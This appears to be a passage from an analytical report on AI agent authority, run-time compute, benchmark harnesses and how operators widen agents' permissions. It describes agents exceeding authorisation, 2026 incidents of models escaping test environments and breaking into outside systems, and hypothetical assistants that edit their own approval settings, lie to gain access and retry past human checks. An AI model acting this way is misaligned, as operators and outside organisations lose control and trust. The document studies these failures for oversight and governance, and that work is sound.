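OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The harness that ARC Prize used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own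 September runs support its explanation.

The standard harness shows how models compare under identical minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what customers might get from a model in the software its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did this.

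This result means that a memory setting deserves as much of an operator's attention as a new model. If the firm lets the accounts assistant keep a memory between invoices, its list of permissions stays the same even as it learns which suppliers the clerk never checks. Better memory can also make oversight harder. The standard harness stores the model's notes in readable form, but the adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

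A harness can also run a model repeatedly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops" as the defining theme of the 2025 competition. These loops improve a program for one task over many rounds, using a feedback signal. Some entrants built them around commercial models that they could not retrain.

### Why a test at one budget does not bound a larger one

AISI's clearest results on long tasks come from The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and a smaller industrial one. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the operator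 needed no special skill to get this gain. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

AISI reports that later models finished the attack, with a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeding in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions, and it could not have distinguished the models that could finish with a larger budget from those that couldn't.

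Larger token budgets also raise AISI's summary measure of performance across many hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A score from a run that stops while results are still improving is therefore a lower bound on what the model can achieve, and the score alone does not show how much better the model could do. Extrapolating to larger budgets is also risky. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, notes that scores often rise with the logarithm of spending or as a power of it, but that there may be no consistent relationship (METR, 2026).

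A pricing mistake in Epoch's mathematics test shows how a budget limit can hide a success. Epoch didn't have a public price for the pre-release Astra, so it used another model's lower rate, which let each run spend nearly twice the intended $300. One run used the extra money to disprove a conjecture from 1931, at a true cost of $405. Epoch later corrected the score to exclude the solution. At the correct price, the run would have stopped at $300 and the result would have looked like an ordinary failure.

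Test budgets are often small compared with the value of the human labour the tasks would require. The blogger joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that each task in WeirdML, a set of machine-learning challenges, would take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while the agents spend a few dollars at most. AISI now tests models at several budgets and looks for the point where they stop reaching harder tasks. This gives a firmer basis for judging a model, but the most important runs are also the most expensive.

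The same problem affects tests of how an agent behaves. Suppose that for each invoice, the accounts assistant has a one in a thousand chance of submitting a payment without asking. A trial on 100 invoices would show this only about 10% of the time, but it would almost certainly happen at least once over 5,000 invoices. A longer run can also reach situations that never arose in the trial, which may change the chance per invoice.

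### When more ability becomes more control

Extra compute expands an agent's control only over systems the agent can reach. Astra spent hundreds of dollars on each of Epoch's problems and could run any program inside its container, a sealed-off computing environment. The container had no network connection, and only the proof file left it. A separate program checked that file, so an agent would have gained nothing by altering its own copy of the mathematical library. With a larger budget, the agent could have settled more conjectures, but it would not have gained control of other computers unless it found a flaw in the container. In The Last Ones, by contrast, the agent had access to a network, so extra tokens let it get further into the simulated company.

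More compute could expand the accounts assistant's control by letting it search for longer. The assistant has a route to administrator control through the deployment service, but may never find it in the few minutes it spends on each invoice. With a day's budget and a memory, it could read through the repository and discover that route.

Parallel copies increase an AI system's control by producing more work than a person can check. Fifty copies of the assistant could produce 1,000 drafts an hour, leaving the clerk 3.6 seconds for each. She could no longer check each draft before confirming it, so the drafts would largely determine which payments go out.

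Repeated attempts can also get past a safeguard, but only if failures have no consequences. Suppose the clerk overlooks 2% of redirected payments. An agent that can try 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the firm suspends the agent the first time she catches one, the chance falls to 2%, because the agent gets a second try only if the first succeeded. Responding quickly to a failed attempt can therefore matter more than making each check slightly more accurate.

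### Run-time compute and rules about training compute

Much regulation of advanced AI applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Regulators measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. This approach relies on training compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that run-time compute weakens the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. A model can become more capable when people use more compute to run it, and this compute doesn't count towards the training threshold. A model trained just below the threshold might therefore become as powerful as models above it without being subject to the same rules. Ord acknowledges that a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual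 run-time compute, because results level off until researchers find better methods.

He also doubts that regulators could simply add run-time compute to the total. One difficulty is that a developer cannot know, when training ends, how much of it each customer will later use. He tentatively proposes that the rules cover any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them further to benefit from run-time compute.

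Ruiloba Portilla replies that thresholds remain workable. He wrote as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement built on such thresholds. He finds from published benchmark results that models trained with more compute score higher at every run-time budget. On one set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached a given score with about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude. If that factor held for each tenfold gap in training compute, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute would need about 3,000 times as many tokens. He also finds that scores eventually level off, so the model with less training might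 never catch up.

This weakens the strongest version of Ord's claim, though less than it appears to. Part of the reply relies on diminishing gains per additional token, but gains per token also shrink when a score rises steadily with each tenfold increase in budget. AISI saw that steady rise on its simulated attack, with no levelling off up to 100 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's data come mostly from question-and-answer tests and far smaller budgets, so the ceilings he found may not apply to long agent tasks.

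How much the extra run-time cost matters also depends on what a threshold is meant to prevent. A developer pays for training once, but the extra run-time cost recurs with every use. A fourteenfold surcharge would therefore discourage a company that serves millions of customers, but perhaps not someone who needs one dangerous result. The cost of running models at a given level of performance is also falling, by a median of 73 times a year on the index that Ruiloba Portilla examined. That rate would offset a fourteenfold surcharge in a little over seven months, although the larger model would become cheaper too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the debate, describes opinion as converging on a middle position, with training thresholds as a first filter and separate rules for how people run the models.

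Ruiloba Portilla finds a second argument from Ord harder to dismiss. A developer could spend heavily on running a model to produce high-quality worked solutions, then train a new model of similar size on them. The new model would give better answers without the extra run-time compute, and the developer could repeat the process. The conditions for this loop exist, because developers have been building smaller models that are cheap to run and the cost of producing these solutions is falling fast. Public data don't show whether any developer is running the loop at scale.

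## Why operators grant an AI system more authority over time

Suppose the accounts assistant performs well for a year. In March the clerk is tired of approving every small bill, so the firm lets the assistant submit payments under $200 without asking her. In June the firm extends this permission to all payments to regular suppliers, whatever the amount. In August the clerk goes on holiday, and the finance manager asks the bank to suspend its phone confirmation for two weeks, then forgets to have it restored. By December the assistant pays most of the firm's suppliers by itself, although nobody at the firm decided that it should.

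There is a general argument that something like this will happen wherever people deploy capable agents. It has four premises:

1. More authority makes a system more useful.
2. Operators judge each extension alone, on a record that the system built up under less authority.
3. Authority is harder to withdraw than to grant.
4. Competitors extend the authority of their own systems.

Stix and colleagues expect that even operators who start out careful will widen an AI system's permissions over time, because the expected gains will favour doing so. The argument is that authority then accumulates until something goes wrong on a scale that nobody can contain. This can happen even if the system doesn't want more authority, as long as people keep finding reasons to grant it.

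### What more authority buys

An agent that has to stop for approval every minute is not much use overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let an automated check review the coding agent's actions in place of the user submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. This is weak evidence that the setting caused the difference, because customers chose it themselves and the busiest teams may have been the keenest to adopt it. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their value.

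Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times employees stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models and software could explain both trends, in which case employees stepped in less because the work had improved, rather than the other way around.

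How much operators lose by taking authority away is another sign of its value. When OpenAI tightened the limits on its research systems in the summer of 2026, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). However, OpenAI had a reason to publicize how much its caution was holding back its work.

Giving an AI system more authority is worthwhile in many cases but not all, depending on how easily someone can catch its mistakes. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. At a wholesale firm, letting an assistant read the order book saves the clerk time at little risk. Letting it submit payments saves her only a tap on her phone and removes the last check on a forged invoice. A careful operator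 could grant access to the order book alone, but payment authority is tempting because the saved taps would be noticeable every day and a forged invoice perhaps once in several years.

Companies that sell AI systems also encourage operators to believe they would gain more by giving those systems more authority. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, at a 50% success rate, with Claude Code's longest stretches of work, which lasted roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because one measures a person's working time and the other the agent's. The Decoder, a technology news site, observes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar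 story.

### Judging an extension on an older record

Eight months of accurate drafts show that the accounts assistant can read invoices, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do if it could submit payments, because it has never had that permission.

OpenAI met a version of this problem with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying, and it had hours to do so. The case isn't a clean test of the premise, because OpenAI had changed both the model and how much latitude it had. It does show that a good record in short runs can fail to predict behaviour in long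 ones. Anthropic made a similar admission about its own incidents that summer, saying that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Judging extensions one at a time also leads operators to underestimate the total risk. Suppose each extension has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious failure within a year, and the finance manager considers 2% acceptable. After she approves ten extensions, the chance of at least one serious failure is about 18%, which she never considered. The true figure could be higher because permissions combine, as those for the repository and the deployment service did.

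Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders in a study sponsored by Cequence Security, a security company with an interest in the results. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 48.5% of the organisations felt very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with least-privilege access. At least 15.8%, or about 32 organisations, were therefore very confident without setting up least-privilege access. When asked how they evaluate an agent's authorisation, 34.2% said they do it when the agent tries to act, 37.6% said they do it in periodic policy reviews, and 21.3% said they rely on standing permissions.

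EMA also found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and that 29.2% of those had suffered a measurable impact, such as financial loss. It attributes the 65% to a gap that widens over time between what an agent's standing permissions allow and what its tasks require. A single survey cannot establish this, because even showing that the gap widens would require measuring the same organisations at several dates. EMA's proposed remedy, tighter control over what agents do, is also close to what a sponsor in this market would want it to recommend.

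Operators don't have to judge extensions this way. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing a system's whole deployment at set intervals and whenever its risk profile changes. OpenAI went further for its own training in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of the most advanced kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. An older record is also useful. If the accounts assistant misread one invoice in ten, the firm would know not to let it pay anyone. Operators can therefore break the habit that the premise describes, if they are willing to do the extra work each time.

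### Justified trust or drift

The best data on whether people loosen their control come from Anthropic's February study of Claude Code. By default the agent asks before each action, but users can turn this off, which Anthropic calls auto-approval. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from start to stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

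Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have learned what the agent does well, and their trust is justified.

The same numbers also fit drift, in which people stop checking because nothing has gone wrong yet. Even at the higher rate, users leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Another 7% of interruptions came from users who had already received enough help. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but much of the extra interrupting is ordinary steering. The Decoder summarised the finding as more freedom without much more intervention,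 which seems fair.

New and experienced users are also hard to compare. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably given up long before. Part of the rise from 20% to 40% may therefore reflect their departure rather than a change in anyone's behaviour. Anthropic also cautions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may be switching to the setup they wanted all along, because the default settings push everyone towards manual approval at the start.

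In Anthropic's other data source, its programming interface for business customers, people were involved in some form in 87% of the agent's tool uses on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Long tasks have more steps, and people don't want to approve each one when there are several hundred. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude did the classifying and, in Anthropic's checks, sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

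By June 2026, users were doing much of this loosening through settings files. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write the program. If both figures are shares of all active users, about 97% of those with a rule had one this broad. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed altogether.

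These figures are somewhat stronger evidence of drift than the February ones. A user who had learned exactly which commands were safe could list them, so a rule that allows every Python program looks more like an attempt to stop the permission prompts. But users approved 97% of the prompts, and paid testers in an Anthropic trial caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, so someone who turned the prompts off may have lost little protection. That would make loosening the rules more reasonable, but it would also make a long record of approved actions poor evidence that the agent deserves more authority.

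Anthropic measured its own product in both cases, and it published the June figures in an announcement defending a change to that product. Software development is also unusual because its results are easy to test. The most useful missing figure is how often users narrow a grant after the agent makes a mistake. It would help distinguish justified trust, which should shrink after a failure, from drift, which would leave the rule unchanged.

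### Taking authority back

Revoking a permission can take seconds, but it is difficult once people have organized their work around it. After a year of automatic payments, the wholesale firm's clerk has other duties, and suppliers expect their money within a day. If the firm withdraws the assistant's right to pay, somebody has to take over the payments. Granting the right required no such rearrangement, because the clerk was already making them.

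Standing rules also stay in force until somebody deletes them. Claude Code's auto mode gets around this by setting aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, so that the automated check still covers those commands. Users hardly notice that some permissions they granted are suspended, because the approval prompts don't return. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

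Events in 2026 provide a rougher test on a larger scale. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Both companies then restricted what their agents could do. The restrictions included pauses, several of which affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model acts and receives a score for the result.

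| Company and period | What it withdrew | What it restored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Limited access, with a monitor that can pause a session |
| OpenAI, July and August | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on models meant for release | A narrower route for running code fairly soon, then other work case by case; much work with its Astra model was still on hold on 18 August |
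| Anthropic, August | Outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones; riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks | The tests and most of the training by 31 August, with new monitoring; some high-risk environments stayed closed |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Both, but with no internet access during training |

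The details of Anthropic's pauses come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News reports differ on the cause of OpenAI's September pause. *OpenAI pauses AI model training after agents probe government websites* (Condon, 2026) connects it with unexpected behaviour by agents on US government sites. *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (Business Standard) traces it to an agent in training that reached an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet connection. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune) quotes OpenAI on the date work resumed.

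These cases show that operators do not always give AI systems more authority over time. Two leading developers took authority away from their agents within weeks of a failure, at considerable cost, and much of the authority they later restored was narrower. As of 23 October, OpenAI's most advanced models were training without internet access, and the company said this would continue until it judged its safeguards adequate. Both companies also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps even when it is not using it.

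A weaker version of the accumulation argument survives. Each large withdrawal of authority followed a failure, while the argument is mainly about the long stretches in which nothing fails. The companies were also restricting their own research systems. Fortune (2026) noted during the August pause that work on customer-facing products continued, as did other research. It would be harder to restrict a product that thousands of firms have built their work around. The pauses also ended quickly, the September one after 11 days. The companies may have fixed the problems by then, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its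 production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's experience also shows that withdrawing a model's authority to use something does not remove its access. After the Hugging Face incident, the company cut back the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for measurements, logs and logins. It later set teams of agents to attack these remaining services, and they found flaws in almost every one, each giving some limited form of internet access. OpenAI could withdraw the authority with one decision, but to remove the access it had to search its whole network for paths that nobody had deliberately granted. The premise is probably strongest here, because an operator can easily forbid an agent to use something but may struggle to enforce the ban.

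### What competitors do

Suppose a rival wholesaler lets its assistant pay suppliers within the hour and earns early-payment discounts. The finance manager now has a reason to stop requiring the clerk's confirmation, regardless of how well her own assistant performs. Stix and colleagues expect the same pressure among companies and states, especially where people believe the winner will take everything.

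AI developers themselves describe the pressure to move quickly. Anthropic's August post distinguishes two kinds of pacing. Within a company, it means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Across the field, it means preventing a race to the bottom, which Anthropic says requires coordination between government and industry. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for this as soon as possible, which it would need less if a developer could slow down alone without losing much.

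Competitors can copy restraint too. OpenAI's disclosure of the July incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic discovered its own cases, and Nolan (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had become the second leading developer to reveal a training pause. This suggests that a public failure at one company makes caution easier to defend at others, though it doesn't prove imitation, because Anthropic also had its own incidents to respond to.

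How far competition pushes operators towards granting more authority depends largely on who bears the harm when the system fails. If the accounts assistant pays a forged invoice, the wholesale firm loses the money and its rival gains an advantage, so the firm can fall behind by being reckless as well as by being slow. This deterrent is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations had no say in how much latitude the agents received. Competition therefore seems most likely to push operators towards granting more authority where extra speed is easy to see and others bear much of the damage.

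### The state of vulnerability

This process ends in what Apollo calls a state of vulnerability, which Stix and colleagues compare to sitting on a powder keg. In that state, people would lose control if something went wrong.

An AI system can gain more control by two routes. On the human-led route, people give an advanced system wide permissions in a high-stakes setting. They may have misunderstood the system or the ways it could do harm, knowingly accepted more risk for more usefulness, or given in to competitive pressure. On the AI-led route, the system gets around its limits, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to reach resources people never meant it to have, and uses those resources to gain more. The routes can also combine, as when an operator leaves an unnecessary connection open and the system finds the flaw in it, much as OpenAI's attacking agents did when instructed to.

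A malfunction triggers the loss of control. It could be misalignment, in which a system's goals depart from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction" without any such departure. Stix and colleagues give a fairly harmless example of a pure malfunction: when asked about one very rare string of characters, some older GPT models answered about an unrelated word. They argue that every deployment carries some risk because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. They conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

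Whether a disastrous malfunction eventually becomes all but certain depends on how fast the yearly risk falls. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the chance of a disaster over a century would be about 63%. If it began at 1% and halved every year as engineers learned, the total chance would stay below 2% however long people waited. But if it fell more slowly, for instance to a half, a third and then a quarter of 1% in successive years, a disaster would still become all but certain in the very long run. Stix and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that every change to a system or its surroundings creates a new risk, so past improvements may not carry over. How much they carry over is an empirical question. Most malfunctions are also too small or too brief to matter, even in a system with wide access.

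The conclusion of the accumulation argument depends on authority growing faster than people's ability to contain failures, but its four premises support only the claim that authority grows. A firm that doubled both its assistant's authority and the quality of its checks might be no worse off.

According to Anthropic's account of 2026, its security team had concluded by early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because employees were using autonomous agents so widely. The company was adding training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings as false alarms. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. By early summer most of the teams had met their targets. So containment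 can catch up when an organisation makes it the priority. But the incidents Anthropic reported in July occurred in tests run by outside partners, an area the company says this effort had missed.

Containment is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An operator under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut back on monitoring before cutting back on the agents.

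If people do reach a state of vulnerability, Stix and colleagues think they can at best keep it from progressing, using testing, monitoring, technical limits and emergency plans. They would refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards. For other deployments, the practical task is to recognize when people have reached this state, which is difficult because the system ordinarily appears to be working well.

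### Losing influence without a failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower danger that involves no malfunction. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can influence these institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions cannot run without their cooperation. If AI systems take over the work, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human interests. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many employees could use their wealth to influence laws in favour of further automation.

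The gradual disempowerment argument resembles the accumulation argument in that each step makes sense on its own and competition discourages anyone from stopping. In the accumulation argument, disaster occurs when a system with too much authority fails, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did exactly what its operator asked, because the harm is the loss of human influence itself.

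Limits on individual agents therefore do less to prevent human disempowerment. Every wholesaler in a country could give its accounts assistant the narrowest possible permissions and still employ no clerks. It would also be hard to tell who or what had effective control, since each assistant would control only a few invoices. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

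One reason to doubt the thesis is that people would still own the companies and hold the votes. If AI systems reliably obey their owners, the more likely danger may be that a few people gain power over everyone else, which is bad but is not the disempowerment of humanity. Much depends on whether owners and voters could still understand and correct institutions whose daily work they no longer do. Usage data from a coding tool cannot show whether they could. The finance manager who follows every recommendation in her monthly report is a small example of the worry, because she still has her formal power but has mostly stopped using it.

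### Deliberate extensions and insiders

Operators sometimes expand an AI system's authority deliberately rather than through drift. Garner Health, one of the customers that Anthropic describes, turned on auto mode for all 550 of its employees through central settings. Someone was responsible for that decision and presumably had a reason for it. It could still be a mistake, but colleagues can examine it and reverse it. Drift involves no such decision, and at the wholesale firm nobody could say on which day the assistant took over paying the bills. Both can also occur together, as when a manager or a vendor deliberately changes a default and most of the people affected go along with it without deciding anything.

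An insider may also extend a system's authority for their own ends. Suppose a firm's finance manager wants to steal from it. Before the firm had an AI assistant, she needed a clerk to confirm each payment, and the clerk might have asked questions. Now she can add an invented supplier to the register and instruct the assistant to treat its invoices as approved. The assistant will pay them every month, and the bank's records will show its account instead of hers. Firms have long divided such duties between people so that a thief needs an accomplice. Giving both duties to one assistant removes that safeguard against anyone who can instruct it.

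The stakes are higher at an AI developer, where an employee might be able to run a very capable model with its safeguards off. Stix and colleagues mention insiders only briefly, as one possible source of misuse that could set off a malfunction. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data and to its models' weights (the numbers that make up a model). It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls should help with carelessness, but an employee who intends to run such an agent will look for a way around them.

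The incidents behind the 2026 pauses are poor evidence of how common such abuse is. The companies traced them to flaws in containment and to the models' own behaviour, and an insider who hides a grant of authority tries not to cause an incident. The remedies for drift also work badly against insiders. If the finance manager reviewed the assistant's permissions once a year, she would discover that she had forgotten to restore the bank's phone confirmation, but she would not report the supplier she had invented. Somebody else therefore has to do the review, using logs that she cannot edit.

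## Agents that act beyond their authority: experiments and incidents

The accounts assistant can also end up with more control than anyone at the wholesale firm chose to give it. Suppose a supplier threatens to stop deliveries over an unpaid bill while the clerk is at lunch. The assistant's login can submit payments as well as draft them, so it pays the bill without permission. An agent can take an unauthorised action like this without any desire for power, just by putting the job ahead of a limit it has misread or lost track of.

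### Four ways to take more than people granted

In this example the assistant used access nobody meant it to use. It could also change its own settings or credentials, for instance by deleting the line that makes it ask the clerk. It could persuade people to grant it more access, perhaps by falsely telling the finance manager that approvals are holding up payments. Or it could pass the work to another agent with wider access, such as one that can edit the supplier register.

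These routes differ mainly in how easily the firm could detect them. An unauthorised payment appears in the bank's records under the assistant's login. A changed setting is easier to miss, and it stays in effect after the task ends. When the assistant passes work to another agent, each may stay within its own permissions, so neither log shows a violation. Persuasion is probably the hardest to detect because it ends in a real grant of authority. Once the finance manager has agreed, comparing the assistant's payments with its permissions would reveal nothing wrong.

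In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work, and found 6,623 failures. Agents acted outside the scope of their task in 498 of these (7.5%), bypassed or disabled a safety or security control in 88 (1.3%), and exceeded their authority in delegating in 42 (0.6%), for example by giving sub-agents excessive permissions.

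Their list of 23 kinds of failure has no entry for persuading a user to grant an agent more authority. This is only weak evidence that such persuasion is rare, because users who were persuaded may not see it as a failure. The closest category is misrepresentation, which made up 17.3% of the failures and includes false reports of what an agent did. An operator who reads a false report of success is more likely to expand the agent's authority.

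The share of Reddit posts about each failure doesn't show how common it is, since people post about whatever annoys or alarms them. Mittal and colleagues also described the failures to 73 experienced users. The kinds these users had encountered most often bore no relation to the kinds most often reported on Reddit. Five of the 17 users who rated the bypassing of security controls had experienced it. Participants tended to rate the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so the Reddit posts and the survey may both miss some of the worst cases.

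### AuthorizationBench: how often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured overstepping under controlled conditions with a set of tests called AuthorizationBench. Each task has what they call an authorisation contract, with three parts:

- an instruction, in the user's ordinary words
- completion criteria, any one of which counts as finishing the job
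- out-of-authorisation actions, which the user did not allow

In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum about it. The contract lists posting through the user's account as unauthorised. In a test run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code, then gave the user the correct fix. The benchmark records separately that the agent completed the task and that it exceeded its authority.

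The test environment does not block forbidden actions, because the aim is to see what an agent does when only its instructions restrain it. Every task can also be finished in a permitted way. A simulated user stays silent until the agent sends a message, then approves requests that fit the task and refuses any on the forbidden list.

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which real agents had exceeded their authority. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286 tasks. The pressure might be a vague instruction, an old instruction that still seems to apply, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a command planted in a document.

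The experiment tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses. Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs in all. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts on authorisation agreed with 97.

The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in the same harness. Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they finished the job (19.1%) as in runs where they didn't (19.7%).

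The 19.2% rate is unlikely to hold in ordinary use. Every task puts the agent under pressure, in a situation modelled on a known failure, with the forbidden action within reach. Much everyday work lacks these conditions. But the benchmark also misses some failures, because it counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, and its runs of about five minutes are too short for failures that take days to develop. For short, routine tasks the true rate is probably well below 19.2%, though the benchmark doesn't measure how far below.

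Overstepping also clusters in particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in each configuration. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 47% of task-configuration pairs would have had at least one violation in their three runs. Only 24.3% did. A configuration that oversteps on a task therefore tends to overstep on it again, so an operator would learn more from trying many tasks than from repeating a few.

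The table compares several pairs of rates from the benchmark. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two underlying rates were equal.

| Comparison | First rate | Second rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% | 0.77 |
| Forbidden action does direct harm, or does none (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% | 20.8% | 0.12 |
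| Malicious injection or benign pressure (87 matched pairs) | 17.6% | 23.5% | 0.002 |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% | Below 0.001, after adjustments |

Overall rates were nearly identical across reasoning-effort settings, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. An agent can use extra reasoning to notice a limit or to find an excuse for ignoring it, so an operator can't count on a higher setting to lower the rate.

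The rates at which agents overstepped when the forbidden action did harm and when it didn't differed by only 2.9 points, which chance could explain. If agents held back mainly to avoid damage, we would expect them to overstep much less when the action does harm. Tests that check only for damage would also miss the 36.6% of violations that occurred in tasks without direct harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent deletes a few old promotions on its own. She loses nothing of value, but she can no longer rely on the agent to leave such decisions to her.

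The agents overstepped more often under benign pressure than when given a planted malicious instruction. One likely reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands, whereas an urgent message from a colleague contains nothing suspicious. The angry supplier may therefore be a harder test for the accounts assistant than a forged command inside an invoice. Attackers could still be at least as dangerous, because they choose the most damaging action available and can keep trying.

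### Why the consultation result is not causal

Agents that consulted the user overstepped about a third less often, but requiring agents to ask might not reduce violations by the same amount, because these agents chose when to ask. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but not for other differences between the runs. For example, an agent may ask more readily when a task's limits are easy to see, and it might have respected those limits without asking.

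Agents also often asked questions too late. They asked the user something in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these they asked only after the first forbidden action.

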